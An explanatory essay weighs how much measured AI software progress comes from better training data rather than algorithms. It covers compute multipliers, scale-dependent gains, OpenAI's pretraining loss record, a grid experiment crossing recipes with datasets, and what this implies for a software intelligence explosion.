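# Training data quality as a driver and limit of AI progress, and whether AI systems could improve their own data

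## Software progress, training data and the idea of an intelligence explosion

Training data is what an AI model learns from: web pages, worked examples, and tasks that come with a way to check the answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now need much less computing power to reach a given level of ability than they did a few years ago. People in the field usually credit better algorithms, but some researchers think better training data explains a large part of the change, perhaps most of it. This matters for forecasts that assume AI systems will take over AI research, because it is unclear whether those systems could improve data as readily as algorithms.

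### Measuring software progress

A developer can improve a model by using more computation to train it. This computation is called "compute" and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The alternative is software progress, which means reaching the same capability with less training compute, through better algorithms or better data. This definition comes from Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

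Suppose a lab's old method takes 100 units of compute to score 60 on a test, and a new method takes 25. The new method's compute efficiency gain, also called a compute multiplier, is 100/25 = 4. If the lab spends 100 units on the new method, it should get a model as good as the old method would have produced with 400. The lab's effective compute is therefore 400 units, which is the compute it spends multiplied by the efficiency gain. Estimates of the yearly gain across the field vary widely, but most are several-fold.

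Both algorithms and data can produce gains of this size. Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit research institute, built Olmo Hybrid, which combines the attention layers of a standard language model with recurrent layers, an older design that processes text in sequence. In controlled comparisons, it matched the accuracy of its predecessor, Olmo 3, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after training on 49% fewer tokens (words and pieces of words). The two models process text at the same rate during training, so the new architecture needed about half the compute, a gain of about 2 times. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by a team that included several Apple researchers, compared models trained on different selections of web documents. Models trained on well-chosen documents reached the same average score on ten standard tests with 21% of the compute that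 unfiltered text required, a gain of 4.7 times.

All this is usually called "algorithmic progress", which hides the second possibility. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a page that tracks the subject, includes algorithms, data quality and training techniques under that label. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic". The algorithmic part can be called the model recipe. It includes everything in a training run except the data, such as the architecture, the optimizer that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights), their starting values, and the schedule that sets the size of each adjustment.

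One problem with this measure is that an improvement may give a larger efficiency gain in a large training run than in a small one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore write the gain as a function of compute, f(C). Training with the new method on compute C/f(C) gives the same performance as training with the old method on C. In the example above, f(100) = 4. If f is constant, small and large developers benefit equally, but if f rises with C, the improvement is scale-dependent. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, seems to be a scale-dependent improvement. In Gundlach and colleagues' comparison, the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. A developer can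 therefore record a growing efficiency gain over the old method just by enlarging its training runs.

Efficiency gains are also hard to measure when models learn from other models. In distillation, a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one, and the usual accounts of training compute leave out the compute used to train the larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model BERT for about 3% of its training compute. By the usual accounting, that is a more than 30-fold gain, but it depended on training BERT first. The same problem affects synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has written or rewritten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* has a separate category for changes that no efficiency figure really captures, such as training on human ratings of a model's answers or extending a model from text to images.

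### The stages of training and the data in each

Most leading developers say little about their training data. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the data for Claude Fable 5 as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anthropic's (2026) summary for another model, Claude Opus 5, adds that the company's crawlers gathered text and images between March 2024 and July 2026. Readers who want a full account have to turn to a smaller open model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data, code and intermediate versions of the model for every stage of its development.

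Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The Olmo 3 team pretrained its models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web crawls, along with academic papers that the team had converted from PDF. In the next step, which the team calls midtraining, it used another 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering. Finally, it trained the models to handle long documents, using 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on the size of the model. For the larger of the two models, all of this took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips.

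Post-training, which turns this text predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks, took about nine more days. The model first imitates demonstrations, each pairing a request with a good response. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step, other models wrote many of these demonstrations, including long passages of reasoning. Companies also buy demonstrations from people. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose, according to *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Olmo 3 then trained on pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other.

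Reinforcement learning comes last, and it uses "data" in a looser sense. The developer gives the model a task and a set of actions, such as running code or clicking on a page. According to Epoch AI, the model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever scored well. The grader may be a software test or another model with a marking scheme. The setting for this process is called a reinforcement-learning environment. Millidge mentions close copies of sites such as Amazon and Airbnb, as well as browsers, terminals and file systems. The developer supplies tasks and graders, but no one has to write out correct solutions, because the model learns from its own attempts.

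These stages depend on one another more than their sequence suggests. Olmo 3's midtraining text already included instructions and passages of reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. Reinforcement learning also has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Millidge suggests that it began to work on language models partly because earlier training had made them good enough to succeed some of the time, and so counts its arrival as substantially an advance in data. Someone who classes reinforcement learning as an algorithmic advance will credit more of the same progress to algorithms and less to data.

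### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

"More data" and "better data" cover several different needs. Forethought separates them as follows:

- **Quantity** is more data of a kind the developer already has, such as more encyclopedia articles, or more coding tasks at the same level of difficulty.
- **Quality** is data that shows the same skills done better. A set of difficult mathematics problems with an expert's step-by-step solutions is of higher quality than one full of careless solutions. Throwing out the careless ones also raises the average.
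- **Coverage** is data that shows knowledge or skills absent from the collection. A developer may hold thousands of finished financial spreadsheets and still have no record of how an analyst builds one.

Fixing one shortage in training data can leave another in place or make it worse. Filtering raises the quality of the data but reduces the quantity. A larger crawl of the web will collect more finished spreadsheets but almost no records of the hours of work behind them, because people rarely publish those.

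Quality is the hardest of these ideas to define, since text is only good or bad for some purpose. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to practice questions from a chosen benchmark, then trains a model on the top-ranked documents. A model trained on documents chosen to match HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, scored 61.5 on HellaSwag and 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25. A model trained on documents chosen to match MMLU scored 53.0 on MMLU and 50.8 on HellaSwag. The two models differed only in the benchmark used to select their data. Even when the aim was general quality, three methods for picking the best tenth of the same collection had only 19% of their chosen documents in common.

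*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), a set of experiments with model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, reports an odd result of the same kind. Models trained on The Pile, a collection from 22 sources that include medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, which consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The test was mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which code and legal opinions probably do little to help with. A programming test might well have reversed the order.

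A claim that data has improved by some factor depends on the choice of test. Millidge says "high quality" means close to the tasks that developers care about or, cynically, close to the benchmarks. Millidge's example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 despite having nearly the same architecture. Llama 2 would probably still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody uses as a test.

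The gains are still real. The Apple-linked team also selected training text to match 39 other benchmarks. The resulting model scored 65.0 on the ten standard benchmarks, which the selection had not targeted, about the same as the 64.8 scored by a model trained on text from a strong general-purpose filter. Targeting only the ten standard benchmarks raised the score on them to 66.5 but lowered the score on the other 39 to 44.2, compared with 46.3 for the general filter. Selecting text for a wider range of benchmarks seems to make a model more broadly capable. Ho's view is similar, though based on guesswork, and he would slightly lower estimates of software progress to account for such tuning to the tests.

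### The software intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine able to improve itself could enter a runaway cycle, an "intelligence explosion", as Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* recalls. In the software version, AI systems take over the research that produces software progress, while the stock of computer chips grows little. Their discoveries make the next systems more capable, or cheaper to run and therefore more numerous, and those systems do more research still. The cycle accelerates if each round of improvement comes sooner than the one before. It dies out if the difficulty of finding new improvements grows faster than the research force. The simplest models express that balance in a single number, the returns to research effort. Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), write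 that the question matters because an explosion could concentrate economic and military power in a few companies or countries, and could be well under way before most of the world knew.

Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate the past rate of "algorithmic" progress, as Forethought acknowledges its own work does. This is safe only if whatever drove past progress responds to automated research as the forecaster assumes. Data could respond faster or more slowly than algorithms, and there are reasons to expect either.

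Much work on pretraining data looks easy to automate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comment appears in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, noted that many past improvements are of a kind that automated researchers could test by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. Millidge is much less hopeful, but is considering a different sort of data. On this view, if progress requires experts to write out their skills one by one and engineers to build an environment for every task, it will be slow and very expensive, and is unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. Greenblatt and Millidge can both be right, because a program can compare text filters without help, but a record of how an accountant works has to come from an accountant, at least at first.

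Limited compute may also affect changes to the model recipe and improvements in data differently. Scale-dependent changes to the recipe help most in ever larger training runs, which are scarce in a software explosion. Ho points out that this obstacle may apply less to data, and that better reinforcement-learning environments might even be enough for an explosion on their own. Ho adds that improvements in data could also depend on scale. Experiments on matching text to benchmarks show some sign of this. Keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10^20 FLOP, while keeping the top 30% worked best at 10^23 FLOP, so a filter that helps a small model can be too strict for a large one.

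Progress in data also depends on the supply of human work, whereas a better optimizer doesn't use up a limited resource. Most of the datasets in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* are selections from the same web crawl, and a selection from a fixed stock can be improved only so many times. Experts can add to the stock, but only up to their own level. Forethought argues that AI systems would have to construct better data than any that exists to go beyond that level, and expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. AI systems can sometimes do this in games. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours of training by playing in a simulated environment. But the rules of chess determine who won, and much research has no equivalent test of success.

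Three questions follow, each depending on the one before it. How much of software progress so far came from data? Can AI systems make better data than people have given them? If so, would a cycle of improvement based on that data accelerate or merely continue?

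## Why better data may explain much of measured software progress

Nobody has directly measured how much software progress came from data. Researchers estimate software progress as a whole from the models that companies have released. They work out how much of the improvement compute can explain and attribute the rest to software. That remainder lumps together the effects of new optimizers, cleaner web pages, and practice questions that resemble the test.

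### Estimating progress from released models

Estimating the rate of software progress requires each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its capability. The datasets are small because companies often keep training compute secret and few tests stay useful for long before models get nearly everything right. Anson Ho of Epoch AI describes two ways to calculate a rate from this data. In one, the researcher picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it over the years, and fits a line to show how fast the compute they needed fell. The line is often fitted to only a handful of models, and some fits give absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold fall per year.

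The other way is to fit a formula to all the models at once. A bare-bones version would be:

score = a × log₁₀(C) + b × t

C is training compute, and t is the release date in years. A model gains a points from ten times as much compute, and models gain b points each year at constant compute. Software progress is then equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(b/a) each year. If a is 10 and b is 5, that factor is about 3.2. If a is actually 5 and b stays the same, the factor is 10. Errors in a greatly affect the estimate because a is in the exponent. The value of b includes the effects of whatever changed from one year to the next, without identifying what changed.

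The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others of hundreds of language models. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.83 a year. They put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of about 22,000, which is closer to 2.5 a year when spread evenly over eleven years. The error bars on the estimates that Ho has since collected range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year.

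Ho acknowledges that the 2024 study wrongly assumed all labs had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could push the estimate up or down, since a lab with a large computing budget may also have better methods, and the formula can't separate the two advantages. Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the study's estimate.

Ho still thinks "several times a year" is about right, partly because of a direct comparison between GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. The two used the same amount of training compute, and the newer model does much better on MMLU. From this, Ho calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. His best guess for all of training is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That guess includes post-training, which the published estimates don't fully capture, and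 he admits that the number might change from one day to the next.

Image recognition is an older case of software progress in which the training data hardly changed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Better data can't have contributed much, because researchers in that field mostly trained on the same collection of labelled photographs, ImageNet. The rate is slower than the usual figures for language models, as one would expect if data explains part of the difference, but image recognition is a different problem, so the comparison is only suggestive.

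### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3

Ho finds his own guess hard to square with what has changed inside the models. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10 times a year would imply a gain of about a million. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network works on each token, and it handles attention and word order differently from GPT-2, but it is hard to see how changes like these multiply to a million. Lower rates leave much less to explain. Six years of progress at 3 times a year give a gain of about 700, and at 2 times a year, the bottom of Ho's interval, the gain is 64.

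Millidge thinks most of the missing factor is data. Writing in August 2025, he argues that few algorithmic advances had a large effect in the previous three years or so. He names midtraining and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and says both depend heavily on their datasets. He also lists smaller advances, such as better ways of dividing work among a model's experts and a new optimizer called Muon. In his account, labs used larger models and larger, better datasets between 2022 and 2024, but left the core training methods more or less unchanged.

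The training data also changed a great deal over the same period. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, which included mathematics and code by chance. Qwen3, with almost the same architecture, was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge believes that a developer with an unlimited supply of Llama 2's data would need orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3. He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. Qwen3 is like a child whose parents have prepared it for exams since birth, and it will outscore an equally gifted child with no schooling.

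Millidge also points to gains at a fixed model size and amount of compute, which scale can't explain, such as those of Microsoft's Phi series, small models trained largely on synthetic text. He thinks outsiders miss these gains because no company releases the model that would reveal them. A GPT-4-sized model trained on GPT-3's kind of data would do much worse than GPT-4, even if someone expanded the old dataset to match. Probably nobody has trained one, so people credit the difference to scale.

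AI labs also spend heavily on data. Surge AI and Scale AI, which sell training data written or labelled by people, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025, and Millidge believes most of it came from the large AI labs. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including reinforcement-learning environments. Presumably they wouldn't spend so much on data if it didn't help, but their spending doesn't show how much the data improves efficiency, and they spend far more on compute.

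Millidge writes from experience in the field and says he has no detailed evidence. The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better targeted. He still thinks the training recipe matters. By mid-2025 he saw large labs adopting bolder architectures, and thought algorithms might contribute more as the easy gains from data ran out. He proposed training models with an old recipe and a new one, each on both old and new data, and said he would bet heavily that the datasets would make the bigger difference. Other researchers have since run an experiment of this kind.

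### The cost of the teacher

Part of the apparent gain from better data may be an artifact of how compute is counted, since the usual figures for a distilled model such as DistilBERT leave out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Suppose the larger model, the teacher, takes 100 units of compute to train, and the smaller model, the student, takes 3. If a model as good as the student would take 100 units to train from scratch, the student looks like a 33-fold gain. But a lab that trained the teacher only to produce this one student has used 103 units, slightly more than it would have used without distillation. If the lab makes 50 students from the same teacher, each one takes 3 units plus a 2-unit share of the teacher's compute, and the gain is 20-fold.

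The size of the gain therefore depends on how many models the teacher's cost is spread across, which an outsider looking at one released model usually doesn't know. A company that learns from a competitor's model pays none of the cost of training it. A lab that is catching up can progress very fast this way, but the lab with the best model has no stronger teacher to learn from.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. Ho notes that some of the studies he collected tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and still found extremely fast progress. He isn't convinced that the explanation fits the numbers.

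### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues, who offer a rival explanation, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring individual improvements. In a small transformer, they changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the model encodes word order, and measured how much extra compute the older version needed. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The team then multiplied the 7.9 by published estimates of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens). The total was about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

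They think growing compute explains most of it. Epoch AI reports that in the first version of their paper, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. (The revised version compares the two at fixed levels of performance, which gives the 7.9 and 29 quoted earlier.) If the gap keeps widening at that rate, moving from the LSTM to an early transformer would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 at 2023 budgets of around 10^22 FLOP.

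Another change gained value with scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more text. Two years later, the "Chinchilla" study found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction makes training 3.7 times more efficient at 2023 compute budgets. They count it as an algorithmic improvement, although a developer who follows the Chinchilla finding needs much more data.

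Together, these two changes account for a factor of about 1,300. Everything else the team included multiplies that by only 2.6, for a total of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions was two inventions producing larger gains as budgets rose.

The main weakness of this conclusion is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer in the study had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by current standards. The runs ended at about 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for the LSTM, so the projection covers roughly five orders of magnitude. The two changes still supplied most of the gain when the team varied the difference in scaling between the two designs by 25% in either direction. But nobody has trained an LSTM at 10^22 FLOP, and the team acknowledges that with enough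 tuning it might do better than projected. Similarly, researchers long thought that a simple optimizer called SGD was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until careful tuning nearly closed the gap.

The measured rate also depends heavily on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each with more compute than the last. The efficiency gain over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2 times. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their own progress every few months, which would keep this distortion small in their internal figures.

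Scale dependence explains less of the difference between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the factor of 352 can't be part of that difference. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, that leaves 3.7 times from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 times from everything else, or about 10 times together. Their study stops at 2023 and leaves out post-training, so the real figure could be higher, but 10 is far below the million or so that progress of 10 times a year would imply. Either software progress since 2019 has been much slower than that, or most of it came from something outside the study, such as data or post-training.

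Gundlach and colleagues' total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. They list data selection among the possible reasons, along with better tokenizers, many small inventions, and errors in their scaling estimates. They ran no experiments on datasets, but they judge from other people's work that most historical web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, although the creators of DCLM, a newer collection, claim a 10-fold gain. Multiplying the total by 3 for data and 1.68 for tokenizers would nearly close the gap, but data would then account for only a factor of 3 out of 22,000.

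The factor of 3 doesn't directly contradict Millidge, who is describing a later period and a different test. It comes from comparing web collections, most of them from before 2024. Millidge is mostly concerned with synthetic and expert-written data from the years since 2022, and with scores on tests of mathematics, code and knowledge. In both accounts, the many small changes to the transformer since 2017 haven't contributed much. Ho thinks that data and scale dependence both matter, but he leans towards data as the explanation for the most recent progress, because capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute.

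### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, gave outsiders an unusual look at the lab's progress by publishing the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the average of −log(p) over the tokens in a passage, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

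OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The first model to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

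Most of the recent improvement came suddenly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the record, leaving out a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

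Meanwhile the finished models improved enormously during the flat years. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he set the losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

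| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, score far above GPT-4o with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

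Post-training can explain gains like these more easily than larger pretraining runs or a better pretraining recipe can. It depends on tasks, graders and demonstrations, which is where Millidge expected the money to go. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers a further hint. Three of the four measures it examined sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of setting, which would mean that models improved fastest on the sort of task they were trained on.

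Even so, better data doesn't explain all of the progress. Reinforcement learning on reasoning was a new method as well as a new use for data, and models also began using much more compute on each answer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist finds that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic only in late 2025. This timing fits a change of method that spread from one lab to another, and nostalgebraist suspects that both changes in speed came from large-scale reinforcement learning.

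Pretraining software may have improved even though the loss stayed flat. OpenAI's record doesn't include the compute used to train each model. If GPT-4o had reached GPT-4's loss with a tenth of the compute, that would be a 10-fold efficiency gain, but the chart would show no progress. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have hidden some improvement, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, so the loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse.

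The steep fall in 2026 is just as hard to assign to data or to algorithms. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although it says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks most of the fall can be explained using public information. In this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. Larger runs followed, on compute the company hadn't been able to use well before. This seems plausible and agrees with OpenAI's explanation. But "research" could mean a better optimizer or a better way of choosing text, and neither OpenAI nor gw says how much each contributed.

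It isn't even clear how large the improvement was in terms of compute. In the usual scaling laws, loss falls towards a floor that no model can get below, because some of the text is simply unpredictable:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, E is its floor, C is compute, and A and α are constants. Gundlach and colleagues measured α at 0.093 for their small transformers on other text. If that value held for OpenAI's code, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would take about 6 times as much effective compute with a floor of zero, and about 100 times as much with a floor of 0.5. OpenAI says it doesn't know what the floor is.

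According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi thinks this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same code with the same tokenizer, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because another company can reach similar losses, the fall in loss is less likely to come from some peculiarity of OpenAI's training data.

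Capability indexes don't show the same sudden break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, while most capability tests reward reasoning over thousands of tokens.

Because a fixed test uses the same code each time, a lower loss means that the newer model predicts that code better. But a developer can lower the loss by adding more code to the training mix, without making the model any better at law or medicine. The developer could also greatly improve its medical or legal data and see almost no change in the loss, and better reinforcement-learning environments wouldn't affect it at all. OpenAI acknowledges that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2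 and GPT-3, given what they trained on.

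## Experiments that separate data gains from model gains

Released models differ in data, recipe and size, so a formula fitted to them can't fully separate their effects. An experimenter can change one and hold the others fixed. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the study mentioned earlier, combines old and new recipes with old and new text. The Dwarkesh Podcast published it in September 2026. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, had argued in June that year that data is the real driver of progress. One of his reasons was that trailing labs catch up within months, which is easier if the leaders' advantage lies in data that other labs can distil from their public models.

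### How the grid study worked

The team picked one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the collections from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger set of filtered web pages. The team trained one model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and collection, using 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP per model. To see how scores rise with compute, it also trained models at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. It trained these with at least three random seeds each, but used only one seed for each of the 49 combinations.

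A fixed budget can pay for a large model that reads little text or a small model that reads a lot. The usual approximation, which the team used, is:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only represent the vocabulary, and D is the number of training tokens. For each combination and budget, the team tried several model sizes and kept the best one. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget would be enough to train a model of roughly 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens.

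Every model used GPT-2's tokenizer and read passages of 2,048 tokens, so the study doesn't measure progress in tokenizers or in handling long documents. The team mainly tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. For six of the recipes, it tested learning rates at five combinations of model size and amount of text, then fitted a formula to set the rate for the others. For OLMo 2, it used the settings Ai2 had published for small models. It then checked that its learning rates were at or near the best values at one of the five budgets.

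Loss on a fixed text would have been less noisy than test scores, but it would have favored whichever collection was most like that text. A model trained on Reddit-linked web pages predicts similar pages well and court rulings badly, while a model trained on The Pile has seen many court rulings. The team did use loss to choose the best model size, which was fair because all the models compared had trained on the same collection.

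The measure for everything else was OLMES, a standard set of ten multiple-choice tests that includes MMLU and HellaSwag. Small models usually do poorly when the options are labelled A to D, so *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) allows a "cloze" format for them, which compares how probable the model finds the text of each possible answer. Generative perplexity, which one reader of the grid study said the team should have used, would probably bring back the same bias. It usually measures how probable another model finds the generated text, and that model has training data too.

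To calculate a compute multiplier, the team plotted score against compute for an old collection and a new one. Suppose a model trained on the old collection scores 40 at 10^19 FLOP, and one trained on the new collection first reaches 40 at 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP. The multiplier is the ratio of the two compute budgets, 12. The same method works for recipes.

### Why the separate gains don't multiply

These are the team's results for 2019 to 2025. The last figure in the table is the yearly joint gain compounded over six years.

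| What changes | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 1.51 times | 12.0 times |
| Model recipe | 1.24 times | 3.7 times |
| Both together | 1.57 times | about 15 times |

The measured joint gain is a third of what it would be if the two gains were independent, which is 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times. The team notes this gap but doesn't explain it. It also says the gains are mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a collection effect explains 88% of the variance in the grid's scores.

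Random error alone is unlikely to explain why the two separate estimates multiply to more than the joint estimate. Even at the low ends of the study's one-standard-deviation ranges, the separate estimates multiply to about 26 times over six years, while the high end of the joint range compounds to about 20 times. However, the team expects the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger than its ranges suggest, because it tuned so few settings.

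A better explanation may be that the 88% is measured in test points, while the multipliers are measured in compute. How much compute a point is worth depends on how steeply scores rise with compute. Suppose that tenfold more compute normally adds 5 points. A 12-fold gain is then worth 5.4 points and a 3.7-fold gain 2.8 points, or 8.2 points together. If the 2025 recipe and text also gain 5 points for each tenfold increase, 8.2 points are worth 44 times the compute. If they gain 7 points, 8.2 points are worth only 15 times the compute. The point gains could therefore add up exactly even if the combined compute gain is well below the product of the separate gains.

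These slopes are invented, but if the real ones differ in this way, the 2025 pair's lead grows with scale. A curve that climbs quickly at small budgets and then levels off could also explain the mismatch, even if the lead doesn't grow.

Some of the overlap may also be real. The additive prediction leaves 12% of the variance unexplained, so it misses a typical cell by about a third of the standard deviation of the scores. The joint gain depends on just one corner of the grid, which pairs the newest recipe with the newest text, and that corner could easily be an exception. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same kind of overlap when they combined changes to the recipe alone. Recipes and text can certainly interact, since the team's version of GPT-3's recipe became unstable when trained on The Pile.

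The joint gain of about 15 times is the most reliable of these figures, because it compares the two pairs directly. Data's share of it depends on which change is made first. If both separate gains start from the 2019 pair, changing the text first gives a 12-fold gain and leaves a factor of 1.25 for the recipe. Changing the recipe first gives a 3.7-fold gain and leaves a factor of about 4 for the text. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92% of the joint gain in the first case and 52% in the second, so it contributes more than the recipe either way, though perhaps only slightly more.

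### Changing only the recipe

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, is a similar experiment. Contestants compete to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss on FineWeb, a filtered web collection, as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The text stays the same, so all the progress comes from the training recipe and the software that runs it. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates that nearly all of this gain came from needing fewer operations, and only a factor of about 1.1 from running them faster.

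Gundlach treats the speedrun as a stand-in for all progress on GPT-2-style models since 2019, which gives a rate of 1.61 times a year. Parker Whitfill found a similar rate in a separate analysis. That rate would compound to about 17 times over six years, far more than the grid study's estimate of 3.7 times for recipes. If the speedrun figure is the better estimate, recipes have improved at least as much as text.

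The gap exists partly because the contestants wanted the fastest recipe at one small size, whereas OLMo 2's recipe also had to train large models reliably. The speedrun also produced the Muon optimizer, which isn't in OLMo 2's recipe but has since been used to train larger models such as Kimi K2. Because the grid study used one published recipe per year, it probably understates what the best recipe could do for a small model.

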